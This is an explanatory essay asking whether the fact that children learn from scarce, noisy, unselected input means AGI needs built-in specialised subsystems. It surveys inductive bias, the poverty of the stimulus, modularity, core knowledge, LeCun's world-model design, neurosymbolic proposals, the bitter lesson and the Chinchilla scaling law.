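# Does human learning from poor everyday input show that AGI needs more than data?

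## The argument in five steps

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to learn and do nearly all the mental tasks that people can. Researchers disagree about what it would take to build one, including the role of data. Children become generally intelligent by learning from what happens around them, most of which nobody arranged to teach them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text on the scale of the internet. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Frank (2023) estimated that these models receive ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as much language as children do. Some people conclude that AGI needs something besides data, and a common candidate is specialised subsystems like those of the brain.

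A supporter would make the case roughly like this. A child hears a modest amount of talk, a good deal of it broken off or garbled, and nobody sorts it first. Machines that learn to converse need vastly more, and their makers clean and select it. If poor input is enough for one learner and not for another, the explanation has to lie in the learners. The human learner has a brain whose parts do different work, such as seeing, remembering and planning, and those parts let it get a great deal out of very little. A machine with the same abilities will therefore need them too. Set out as steps:

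1. Everyday human input is scarce and poor.
2. Machines need input that is plentiful and clean.
3. So the difference lies in the learner.
4. The difference consists of specialised subsystems, parts that each do one kind of work.
5. Any AGI must have such subsystems too.

Supporters differ in how far down this list they go. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an undated page on a Wellesley College site by a parent of two small children, argues from how little input a child gets that AGI will take fundamental breakthroughs, which larger language models will not supply. It does not insist that AGI needs any particular subsystem. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum said in a talk that MIT reported that people are intelligent at simple things from the start of life and build on that, whereas today's AI can "start very dumb and become very smart".

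Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, come closest to the whole argument. They complain that staff at AI companies do the work of learning for the model. Engineers collect and filter the data, decide the order of training and check the results, and the finished model then learns essentially nothing from use. They propose a System A that learns by observing, a System B that learns by acting, a memory for past episodes, and a System M that controls which of these runs, when, and on what data. System M's basic rules would be fixed in advance, as evolution might have fixed them in animals. They admit that this is a blueprint, with no working system yet. They argue that an AI system must be able to learn by itself to be reliable in the real world, which is a weaker claim than step 5.

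### Three ways for data to be poor

Step 1 uses "poor" for three different problems with data. The data can be scarce, noisy (some examples are wrong), or unselected (nobody chose them to teach anything). Evidence for one problem is not evidence for the others, because a child could in principle hear very few sentences, all of them perfect, or a great many sentences with nothing new in them.

Writers on child language have often failed to distinguish the ways in which a child's input can be poor. In *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, Pullum and Scholz (2002) counted six ways in which their colleagues had called it deficient: it is finite, incomplete, different for every child and full of slips, it doesn't show which sentences are wrong, and no one rewards the child for progress. The term "unselected" needs particular care, because children select some of their input themselves.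 Dupoux and colleagues point to experiments in which infants turn towards faces and voices and look longest at sequences that are neither too predictable nor too chaotic.

Step 2 has the same three strands in reverse. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh stresses selection as much as quantity. He says companies pay experts to produce worked examples and marking schemes for one narrow skill after another, even for turning old documents into well-formatted Word files, with at least hundreds of experts for each skill. This shows what data developers use, but step 2 needs the stronger claim that a machine could not manage with worse data.

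### Why no learner works from data alone

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that pass numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a parameter. In training, the network makes a prediction, a formula measures the error, and a procedure shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After a great many repetitions of this, the predictions become good. Training does not change the architecture, which is the set of units and how they connect.

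A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, the model attempts a task, often hundreds of times or more, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

None of this gets anywhere without some built-in preference among explanations, as a very small case can show. Suppose a learner sees three points, (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and has to predict the value at 4. A learner that fits only straight lines finds y = 2x and predicts 8. A learner that allows any curve at all is stuck, because every curve of the form

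y = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

passes through all three points. The added term is zero at 1, 2 and 3, whatever the number c. At 4 it equals 6c, so the prediction is 8 + 6c: 8 if c is 0, 14 if c is 1, −4 if c is −2. The data are perfectly clean and they rule out none of these. Whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations to others before it has seen any data is its inductive bias, and here the restriction to straight lines does all the work.

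The same example separates the three kinds of poor data. Fifty more readings at x = 1 would make the data plentiful but would not help the any-curve learner predict the value at x = 4. If someone miscopies the middle point as (2, 5), the any-curve learner fits a curve through the wrong point, while the line closest to the three points (by the usual least-squares measure) still gives about 8.3 at x = 4. A good bias helps with both scarcity and noise, but only if it suits the world. If the true rule had been the curve with c = 1, the straight-line learner would have confidently predicted the wrong value.

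The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, is a general mathematical result of this sort. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with an example. Each morning for three days you guess whether your oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. The three days have eight possible histories. There are 128 possible learning rules, because a rule must give a guess for each of seven possible pasts (no days yet, two one-day pasts, four two-day pasts). Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. If all histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average, so guessing "same as yesterday" does no better than guessing "the opposite of yesterday".

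Treating all histories as equally likely is odd, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. A weaker claim still holds, which is that any procedure that draws conclusions from data alone must contain an inductive bias. This applies to both children and language models. So nobody in this debate can coherently defend learning from data without any inductive bias, and the dispute is over which biases general intelligence requires and where they come from.

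People have often used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue for specialised subsystems, on the grounds that no general-purpose learning method exists and each domain needs its own. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes this use of the theorem, then argues for a general preference for simplicity. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) develop that reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that outputs them. Almost all possible data are close to incompressible: of all strings of a given number of bits, at most 1 in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. The theorem therefore averages over data that are nearly pure noise and very different from real data.

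The researchers then tested whether a bias meant for one domain is useful in others. They took tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as if they were pictures, and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks learned the tables well enough for the researchers to prove limits on their error on new cases. Language models, even untrained ones with random parameters, favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones. These results suggest that a single broad preference can be useful in many domains. The experiments remove the theorem as support for step 4, but they do not explain a child's efficiency, because they do not measure how much data such a preference saves.

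### The poverty of the stimulus

The argument about AGI descends from an older one in linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) made all three complaints about what children hear. He described "the degenerate quality and narrowly limited extent of the available data", and noted that much actual speech consists of fragments and deviant expressions and that many children learn perfectly well without special teaching. Yet he observed that children all arrive at much the same grammar, whatever their intelligence or motivation. He inferred that a learner with no advance information about the general character of language could hardly acquire much of its structure. He concluded that the child must start with a schema of what a grammar can be, which he attributed to millions of years of evolution or to deeper principles of neural organisation.

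One of Chomsky's examples is how English forms questions, by moving an auxiliary verb in front of a noun phrase of any length. A rule that reversed the word order of the sentence would be easier to state, but on his theory no human language could form questions that way, and a child would never try it.

This became known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Pearl (2021), in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*, reconstructs it much like the example of three points on a line. In Pearl's version, the data fit several hypotheses but children reliably settle on the right one, so they bring something to the data. For example, a child has to learn that ordinary English questions put "what" at the front ("What did this penguin do?"). A looser grammar would also permit "This penguin did what?" as an ordinary question. The looser grammar allows every sentence the stricter one does,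 so no correct sentence the child hears can refute it.

Lasnik and Lidz (2016), who defend the argument in *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, say that noise such as slips of the tongue is separate from that puzzle. They treat the puzzle as a case of David Hume's problem of induction, which is that finite experience alone cannot settle what lies beyond it. Defenders and critics have mainly disagreed about whether the relevant sentences are really missing from what children hear. Pullum and Scholz examined four cases from the literature and concluded that none held up, because relevant sentences did occur in ordinary language. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, replied that a few such sentences are not enough to learn from.

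Even where the argument succeeds, it shows less than people often think. Pearl separately asks whether what a child brings to the data is innate and whether it is specific to language. The child may have learned it earlier from other data, although that chain of learning must start from something innate. What is innate need not be specific to language. In one known solution to the penguin puzzle, which relies on general learning, the learner notices that many sentences the looser grammar would produce never occur, and counts their absence against that grammar. In a note in the 1965 book, Chomsky denied that language learning must belong to an entirely separate component of the mind or brain. In 1971, in a passage Lasnik and Lidz quote, he allowed that his principles might be special cases of more general principles of mind.

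Chomsky later applied the contrast to machines in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a 2023 essay with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull. The essay describes the mind as an elegant system "that operates with small amounts of information" and contrasts it with a program trained on terabytes of data. According to The Conversation, Chomsky did not believe that neural networks were the right architecture for reproducing human intelligence.

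### Where the steps come apart

Step 3 holds only if the child and the machine get comparable input, and they may not. Frank offers three possible explanations of human efficiency, which may all be true: evolution has prepared the brain, children have rich sensory experience to attach words to, and much of what they hear comes in conversations they take part in. The last two are about the input rather than the learner, so to the extent that they explain the gap, step 1 undercounts what children receive.

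Even if step 3 is true, step 4 does not follow, because learners can differ in many ways that don't involve specialised parts. The two learners in the toy example differ in a single assumption, and neither has subsystems. Dwarkesh, who is also impressed by human efficiency, suspects that evolution found good settings for learning and good loss functions (the measures of error that training tries to reduce), while experience fills in the equivalent of the parameters. If so, people inherit a better general way of learning. Frank's remarks on evolution are compatible with either specialised subsystems or better general learning, since they cover both inborn knowledge of objects and agents and broader constraints on how a brain learns. A supporter of step 4 therefore needs evidence about brains and children that favours subsystems over these alternatives.

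There is a similar gap between step 4 and step 5. Even if people do depend on specialised subsystems, a machine might reach the same abilities by another route. The simplest route is more data. The any-curve learner has no bias towards straight lines, but it will answer 8 at 4 if it is given the point (4, 8). Data can replace a bias wherever someone can foresee the questions. Dwarkesh thinks AI companies will automate common office work in roughly this way, and that gross inefficiency need not stop them, because they pay for the training once and spread the cost over billions of uses. He expects it to work less well in jobs where unfamiliar problems come up every day.

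A supporter can try to close this gap by including the capacity to learn in the definition of intelligence. *AI Learning Efficiency* holds that this capacity is an important part of intelligence, so a system that learns badly would be narrow whatever else it could do. That is a reasonable requirement for an AGI, but a supporter would still have to show that a system needs specialised subsystems to learn well.

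## The view that general intelligence needs built-in specialised systems

People who hold this view argue that nearly everything a person has to learn involves solid objects, other people with aims of their own, places and quantities. A learner that already has these ideas can use its experience to learn what is new in a task, instead of first having to work the ideas out from data. On this view, evolution gives children the right equipment at the start, and a machine would need it too. Supporters disagree about whether this equipment consists of separate mechanisms, concepts, or a plan of connected parts whose knowledge is nearly all learned.

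### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the classic account of specialised mechanisms, or modules, in a 1983 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that Fodor listed nine features and counted a system as a module if it had most of them to a fair degree. The most important feature is encapsulation, which means that a module can use only its input and its own store of information while it works, and nothing else the person knows. For example, the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them.

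A module also deals with one narrow subject, such as faces or sentence structure. It runs automatically (an English speaker cannot hear English as mere noise), takes half a second or less, and produces fairly simple results, on the level of "dog" rather than "proton". People have no conscious access to its intermediate steps. A module has its own brain circuitry, so an injury can destroy it and leave the rest intact, as when someone loses only the ability to recognise faces. It develops on a regular timetable, as speech does in children everywhere. If a module's store of information is innate, experience only has to trigger it, which should take much less data than learning it would.

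Critics dispute that even seeing and hearing work this way. When a cough covers the first sound of a word ending in "eel", listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentions an orange. Their hearing therefore seems to draw on the sentence's meaning. A brain region that researchers once thought was only for faces also responds to cars and birds. According to the encyclopedia, the critics' case is weaker than they claim, because many supposed effects of belief on sight may be effects on judgement or attention instead.

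Fodor himself raised a bigger problem for step 4. He argued that a module cannot decide what to believe, because it can use only its own store of information. Any fact may turn out to be relevant to any other, as astronomy sometimes is to archaeology, and the plausibility of a belief depends partly on how simple the whole set of beliefs would be with it included. He concluded that general reasoning is not modular, and he doubted that science would ever explain it. But the ability to apply anything you know to a new problem is a large part of what makes intelligence general. If Fodor is right, modules supply useful information and something unspecialised does the reasoning.

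Others have replied that the whole mind is modular, a view called massive modularity. In 1992 Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that our ancestors repeatedly faced the same problems, such as finding food, shelter and mates. They argued that specialised mechanisms solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones, so natural selection would have filled the mind with them. The philosopher Richard Samuels objected that a few general problem-solvers with a library of specialised programs might do as well. His objection matters for machines because a general learner could acquire such a library from experience.

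The philosopher Peter Carruthers made the fullest case for this view in 2006, having earlier called the mind "massively, but by no means wholly, modular" in *Moderately Massive Modularity*. He argued that a complex organism can evolve only if selection can change its parts separately. Critics answer that many traits cannot change separately. Changing the number of lungs, for example, would disturb the body's left-right symmetry, and the sizes of different brain areas seem to be linked too. Carruthers also argued that a mental process that had to search everything a person knows would never finish, so each process must have access to only part of that knowledge. Samuels replied that a process can have access to all of it without searching all of it, much as library users have access to every book without reading them all.

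The argument from computing time is more interesting for AGI than the arguments from evolution, because it would apply to any computer if it worked. The arguments from evolution would show at most why brains are modular, and machines don't have to be produced by natural selection.

To extend modules to the whole mind, Carruthers also had to weaken the definition of a module. He agreed that central reasoning cannot consist of modules in Fodor's sense, and he dropped encapsulation, speed and innateness from the definition. He required little more than that a part can fail separately and that the rest of the mind cannot observe its workings. The weaker definition makes step 4 easier to accept, but it no longer implies that anything has to be built in, because a network could form such parts in training.

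### Core knowledge

Another version of the view holds that concepts must be built in, but leaves open what mechanism reasons with them. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed that infants have core knowledge of objects, agents, number and space. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) apply this idea to AI in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They concentrate on two pieces of what they call start-up software: intuitive physics and intuitive psychology.

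By two months of age, and perhaps earlier, infants expect objects to keep existing, hold together, move along smooth paths and not pass through one another. At around six months, they expect a liquid to get past a barrier that would stop a solid. Infants also expect agents to have goals and pursue them efficiently, and from about three months they distinguish between neutral characters and those who hinder others.

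To show how this knowledge might help, Lake and colleagues discuss Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A neural network called DQN, published in 2015, learned to play it by reinforcement learning. After about 924 hours of play, it scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games player who had practised for roughly two hours. Two of the researchers watched an expert on YouTube for two minutes and matched the professional's score within 20 minutes of play. Lake and colleagues suggest that viewers see the expert as someone with goals. If the expert avoids the birds, a viewer can infer that the birds are probably dangerous without having to die in the game to find out.

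Later versions of DQN reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score with better training methods and no added concepts of physics or psychology. A high score in the game therefore did not require building in such concepts. However, the networks still learned more slowly than people, and after two hours of play, one of the improved versions was barely better than random.

Lake and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the start-up software they propose is innate or learned in the first months of life. They also set aside AI that does not try to imitate human thinking. They call that approach perfectly reasonable and recall that the Wright brothers succeeded after people stopped imitating birds. Their proposal therefore does not support step 5.

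### How much data prior knowledge saves

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a video game. They designed a simple game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, fetches a key and opens a door. To keep players from using some of their prior knowledge, they made versions that hid different familiar cues but kept the same layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

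| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unfamiliar sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects become plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects look like the wrong thing (ice cream for spikes) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
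| Objects are plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues about objects are hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people moved about almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers had to more than double the pay.

To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to look at, the researchers trained a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game with similar changes. Hiding the meaning of objects, hiding the objects among decoys or disguising empty space made no significant difference to the program. It needed nearly twice as many steps only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to the program's convolutional network, which applies the same detectors across the whole picture and so has a built-in bias towards treating similar-looking things similarly.

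But the knowledge people brought to the game may not have been innate. Nobody is born knowing that keys open doors. A supporter of built-in systems can answer that the most general ideas mattered most, and that these are the ones infants show earliest. On this account, infants show the idea that distinct objects are worth investigating at about two months, and the idea that things that look alike act alike at three to five months. Appearing this early is some evidence that the ideas are innate, but even two months gives infants time to learn. Dubey and colleagues suggest that programmers could either build such knowledge into a machine or let the machine accumulate it over many tasks.

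Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

The most direct evidence that built-in structure can give a machine human speed comes from Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. Their program, EMPA, starts with a small language for describing games. The language has terms for kinds of object, for how they move (including whether they chase or flee), for what happens when two of them touch (one pushes, destroys or picks up the other, for example), and for what counts as winning or losing. To learn a game, EMPA looks for the description that best explains what it has seen, using Bayes' rule:

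p(description | observations) ∝ p(observations | description) × p(description)

Every description starts with the same probability, so the only bias among games comes from what the language can express. Even with only ten kinds of object, it can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games. That is about 2¹²⁵, so 125 observations that each eliminated half of the remaining games would leave only one. Real observations seldom divide the games so evenly. EMPA plans to touch kinds of object it has not touched yet, because those contacts are the most informative.

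The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, in which every object appeared as a coloured square. They measured efficiency as

(levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ steps taken).

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps gets an efficiency score of 0.005, while one who wins two of the five in 250,000 steps gets 0.0000032, about 1,560 times lower. EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games and beat people on about two-thirds. Double DQN, a later version of the network that struggled with Frostbite, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, including 45 where it was more than 1,000 times less efficient.

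The vocabulary alone was not enough. When the researchers replaced EMPA's curiosity-driven exploration with mostly random exploration, or removed parts of its planner, it failed to win any levels in many games. This favours a design with several specialised parts, at least for a learner of this kind.

EMPA had two large advantages, though. It received a list of objects and their positions, whereas people had to make sense of a screen. And the games were written in the same language that EMPA used to describe them, so the right answer was always among its candidates. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well where that language fits the task less closely. They also say that systems with less built-in structure might learn as fast, and they do not claim to know where people's prior knowledge comes from.

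A similar case in vision is the Recursive Cortical Network, which the company Vicarious published in 2017. Its design, inspired by neuroscience, represents the outline of a shape separately from its surface. It learned from few examples to read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep programs out. Its assumptions about shapes helped it do this, but they would not help a system learn to plan a journey.

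In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger tried to build a more general system. Their program, AlexNot, searches for short programs that explain a set of examples, guided by pattern-matchers based on core knowledge. It contains no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, at $0.000035 a puzzle. The best language models now solve nearly all such puzzles. AlexNot is evidence that built-in concepts can make some reasoning extremely cheap, but not that a machine needs them to reason well.

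### LeCun's six parts

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, wants to build in parts and let them learn their contents. LeCun (2022) set out the design in a position paper, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes its six modules:

- The configurator adjusts the other parts to suit the task at hand.
- Perception takes signals from sensors and estimates the present state of the world, concentrating on what the task requires.
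- The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts what could happen next, including the results of actions that the system is considering.
- The cost module produces a single number for how badly off the system is. Part of it is fixed by design and registers things like damage. The rest, called the critic, learns to predict that cost in the future.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions and looks for the one with the lowest predicted cost.
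- Short-term memory keeps track of present and predicted states and their costs.

Suppose the system is driving towards a crossroads. Perception registers a car on the side road. The world model predicts that the car may stop or may keep going. The second possibility has a high cost, so the actor selects a plan to slow down.

LeCun thus accepts designed subsystems but rejects much of core knowledge theory. According to Meta AI, babies learn from observation that hidden objects still exist, whereas Spelke's followers think infants expect this from the start, or almost from the start. LeCun also estimates that children receive a great deal of data through vision.

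The world model is the hardest part to build. A model that tried to predict every detail of a video would waste resources on things like the movement of leaves beside the road. To avoid this, LeCun proposes the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One network turns a stretch of video into a summary made of numbers, another does the same for the next stretch, and a third learns to predict the second summary from the first. Because JEPA doesn't have to predict pixels, the summaries can leave out unpredictable details. If every stretch of video got the same summary, prediction would be perfect but useless, so training also rewards summaries for carrying as much information as possible about the video. An extra variable represents what the first stretch leaves undecided, such as whether another car stops, and training minimises the information in it.

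In 2022 much of the rest was undecided, including how to train the critic and the configurator and how to use the short-term memory. LeCun has since left Meta to pursue the programme at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). According to Fortune (2025), AMI's aims include building systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. LeCun was still calling large language models a dead end in July 2026, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

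AMI raised $1.03 billion when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The scientific results are more limited, and they concern the world model. In Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), the company says it aims to build models that ignore unpredictable detail, as in JEPA. French Tech Journal describes LeWorldModel, a JEPA that learns from raw pixels. Preprints from LeCun's circle in late May 2026 supported JEPA's training target but found that current models are brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). That September, one of AMI's vice-presidents said that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). AMI has yet to show a machine in which all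 six parts work together, so the design remains a hypothesis about what AGI needs.

A world model can also be built on its own, rather than as one of the six parts in LeCun's design. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a single transformer, the type of network that language models use, trained on text, images, video and 3D scenes together. World Labs reports that the model outperforms the best specialised models at reconstructing scenes in 3D and improves with more computing power. Atlas generates and simulates scenes but, unlike LeCun's proposed system, does not choose actions, so it is an alternative to only one part of his design.

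### Marcus's case for symbols

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would build more into AI systems than LeCun would. He wants hybrid "neurosymbolic" systems that combine neural networks, which pick up statistical patterns, with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules. The rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, for example, works for any three people, including people who appear in no training data. Marketplace (2025) summarised one part of the proposal as people partly programming the rules of the world into the algorithms. In an essay quoted by Simanaitis Says (2025), Marcus suggests starting with basic concepts such as time, space and causality, which might help a system organise its data. This partly answers the worry that hand-built structure will not carry over to new domains, since nearly all domains involve time and causality.

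In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue against the claim that scaling is all you need, because large models still have trouble reasoning reliably with symbols. They call hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems the most promising path to systems that both recognise patterns and reason robustly. They also admit that the field is a "broad church" with many possible designs. That breadth makes their position hard to test. Many language models now write and run ordinary computer programs while working on an answer, and a computer program is a symbolic system. If that counts as neurosymbolic, Marcus is right that symbols help, but the symbolic part is a general tool that a trained network has learned to use, with no built-in knowledge of time, space or causes.

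In his latest criticism, *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) instead complains mainly that language models are too expensive and unreliable to repay the money spent on them, though he allows that there is an argument that they are improving. High costs would be a reason to want more efficient learners, but they would not show that efficiency has to come from symbols.

Scientific American reports that LeCun, despite his interest in designed parts, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake". He bases this on his "bitter lesson" that general methods that use growing computing power beat built-in human knowledge in the long run.

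## The view that scale and general methods are enough

People who hold this view think that a learner needs no built-in systems for objects, other people or places, because a general method with enough computing power will find whatever structure the world has. They make two separate claims. The first is that developers can reach AGI by scaling up general methods, which would make step 5 false. The second is that humans learn from little data because the brain is itself a very large general learner, which would make step 4 false.

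### The bitter lesson

Support for the engineering claim comes largely from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of research that methods able to use more computation eventually outperform those that rely on researchers' knowledge of a problem, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the computers they have now, in which case adding their own knowledge is one of the few ways to do better. This helps for a while, but much more computation soon becomes available.

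Sutton gave four examples. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode a human understanding of chess. Go programs succeeded 20 years later by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with networks that learn their own.

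Sutton argues against building in core knowledge. He thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that developers should stop looking for simple ways to build in ideas of space, objects or multiple agents, which make up most of Spelke's list. He wants them to build in only the methods that can discover such things. His view still allows for inductive bias. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which gave the game-playing program of Dubey and colleagues its bias towards treating similar-looking things similarly. That bias is useful for almost any picture, and it doesn't hinder progress as computers improve.

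The history is good evidence about computation but much weaker evidence about data. In chess and Go, a program given the rules can play as many games as computing time allows, so more computation produces more data. None of the four examples tests what happens when computation grows while the data stay fixed at the amount a child receives. The lesson therefore makes it more plausible that a machine with plentiful data can do without built-in knowledge, but it does not explain how a child learns from much less.

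Sutton himself doubts that his essay is a reason to make language models bigger, though many people have cited it as one. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he agreed that language models are a way of using massive computation, at least until they reach the limits of the internet, but said they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a knowledge-based approach that lost.

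Sutton objects that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system has to learn what will happen if it acts. He also thinks that predicting the next token is not a real goal, because the prediction doesn't change anything in the world. Patel replied that reinforcement learning already gives language models goals, such as solving olympiad mathematics problems, and that what they learned from text could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, since a program can compute the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. He admitted that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but said that in practice it always has been, and speculated that researchers get locked into that approach.

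Sutton would have AI systems learn from a continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards, as he thinks all animals do. "Squirrels don't go to school," he said. Nobody selects or cleans that stream, so it is poor input in the sense used in step 1. Sutton thus shares the suspicion that today's models learn from the wrong kind of data, but he rejects specialised subsystems as the remedy. His alternative is still mostly a research programme, since no system that learns only from its own experience yet has the general abilities of a language model.

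### The scaling law

The claim about people needs numbers, and a scaling law can supply some. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Its nickname is the Chinchilla law, after a model that they went on to build. It predicts a model's error, L, from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in its training data, D:

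L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The error is the average of −ln p on new text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. An error of 0 would mean that the model was always certain and always right. An error of 2 means that it typically gave the right token a probability of about one in seven. The three terms add up to the total:

- E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Nobody can predict text perfectly, because writers often could have chosen a different word.
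- A/N^a is the error that comes from limited size. A network with few parameters can only approximate the best possible predictions.
- B/D^b is the error that comes from limited data, assuming that training makes a single pass through the text.

A and B set how large the last two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as the model and the data grow. The researchers found all five constants by fitting the formula to their results.

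Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants fitted those results badly. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a chart. One problem was that b had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. The other was that the fitting program averaged errors it should have summed, so it stopped before it reached the best fit. The original team confirmed this.

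| | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The correction makes data somewhat more valuable. Doubling the training text removes 22% of the data term with the corrected constants, up from 18% with the original ones. The original constants also implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which matches the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla.

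### The brain as a very large model

The law suggests that humans may learn from less data because the brain is larger than current models. Since the law adds the size and data terms together, a larger model can reach the same error with less data. The human brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and the strength of a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter. Dwarkesh puts the number of synapses at 100 trillion and the size of the largest current models at about 5 trillion parameters. By these figures, the brain is 20 to 30 times larger.

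Supporters can also explain why brains and language models ended up so different. An AI company has limited computation, which it can use for a larger model or for more text, so it balances the two. An animal's lifetime limits its experience, but evolution can give it more synapses if the animal can find the extra food. Natural selection would then favour an enormous network that learns from very little data. On this account the learners really do differ, as step 3 requires, but the difference is due to size rather than specialised subsystems.

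Counting a synapse as one parameter is a guess, and much of the brain deals with things other than language. But the argument has a bigger problem, which would remain however large we assumed the brain to be.

### How much data extra size can save

The law itself gives the answer. Take a developer with a fixed amount of computation. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a model that is 1% larger has to manage with about 1% less data. The extra size reduces the size term by a% of its value, and the lost data increase the data term by b% of its value. When the developer has found the best balance, these two changes cancel out:

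a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times as large as the data term, and the two together come to

(1 + b/a) × B/D^b.

Now suppose that parameters become free and the developer uses an unlimited number. The size term vanishes. A smaller amount of data, D′, will give the same error as before, provided that its data term is no larger than the two old terms combined:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

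Rearranging this gives the most data that extra parameters can save:

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The saving is a factor of about 8.5 with the original constants and about 7 with the corrected ones. Dwarkesh, who rounds the factor to ten, objects to the brain-size argument because this saving is far smaller than the data gap. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, somewhere between 50,000 and 500,000 times as many.

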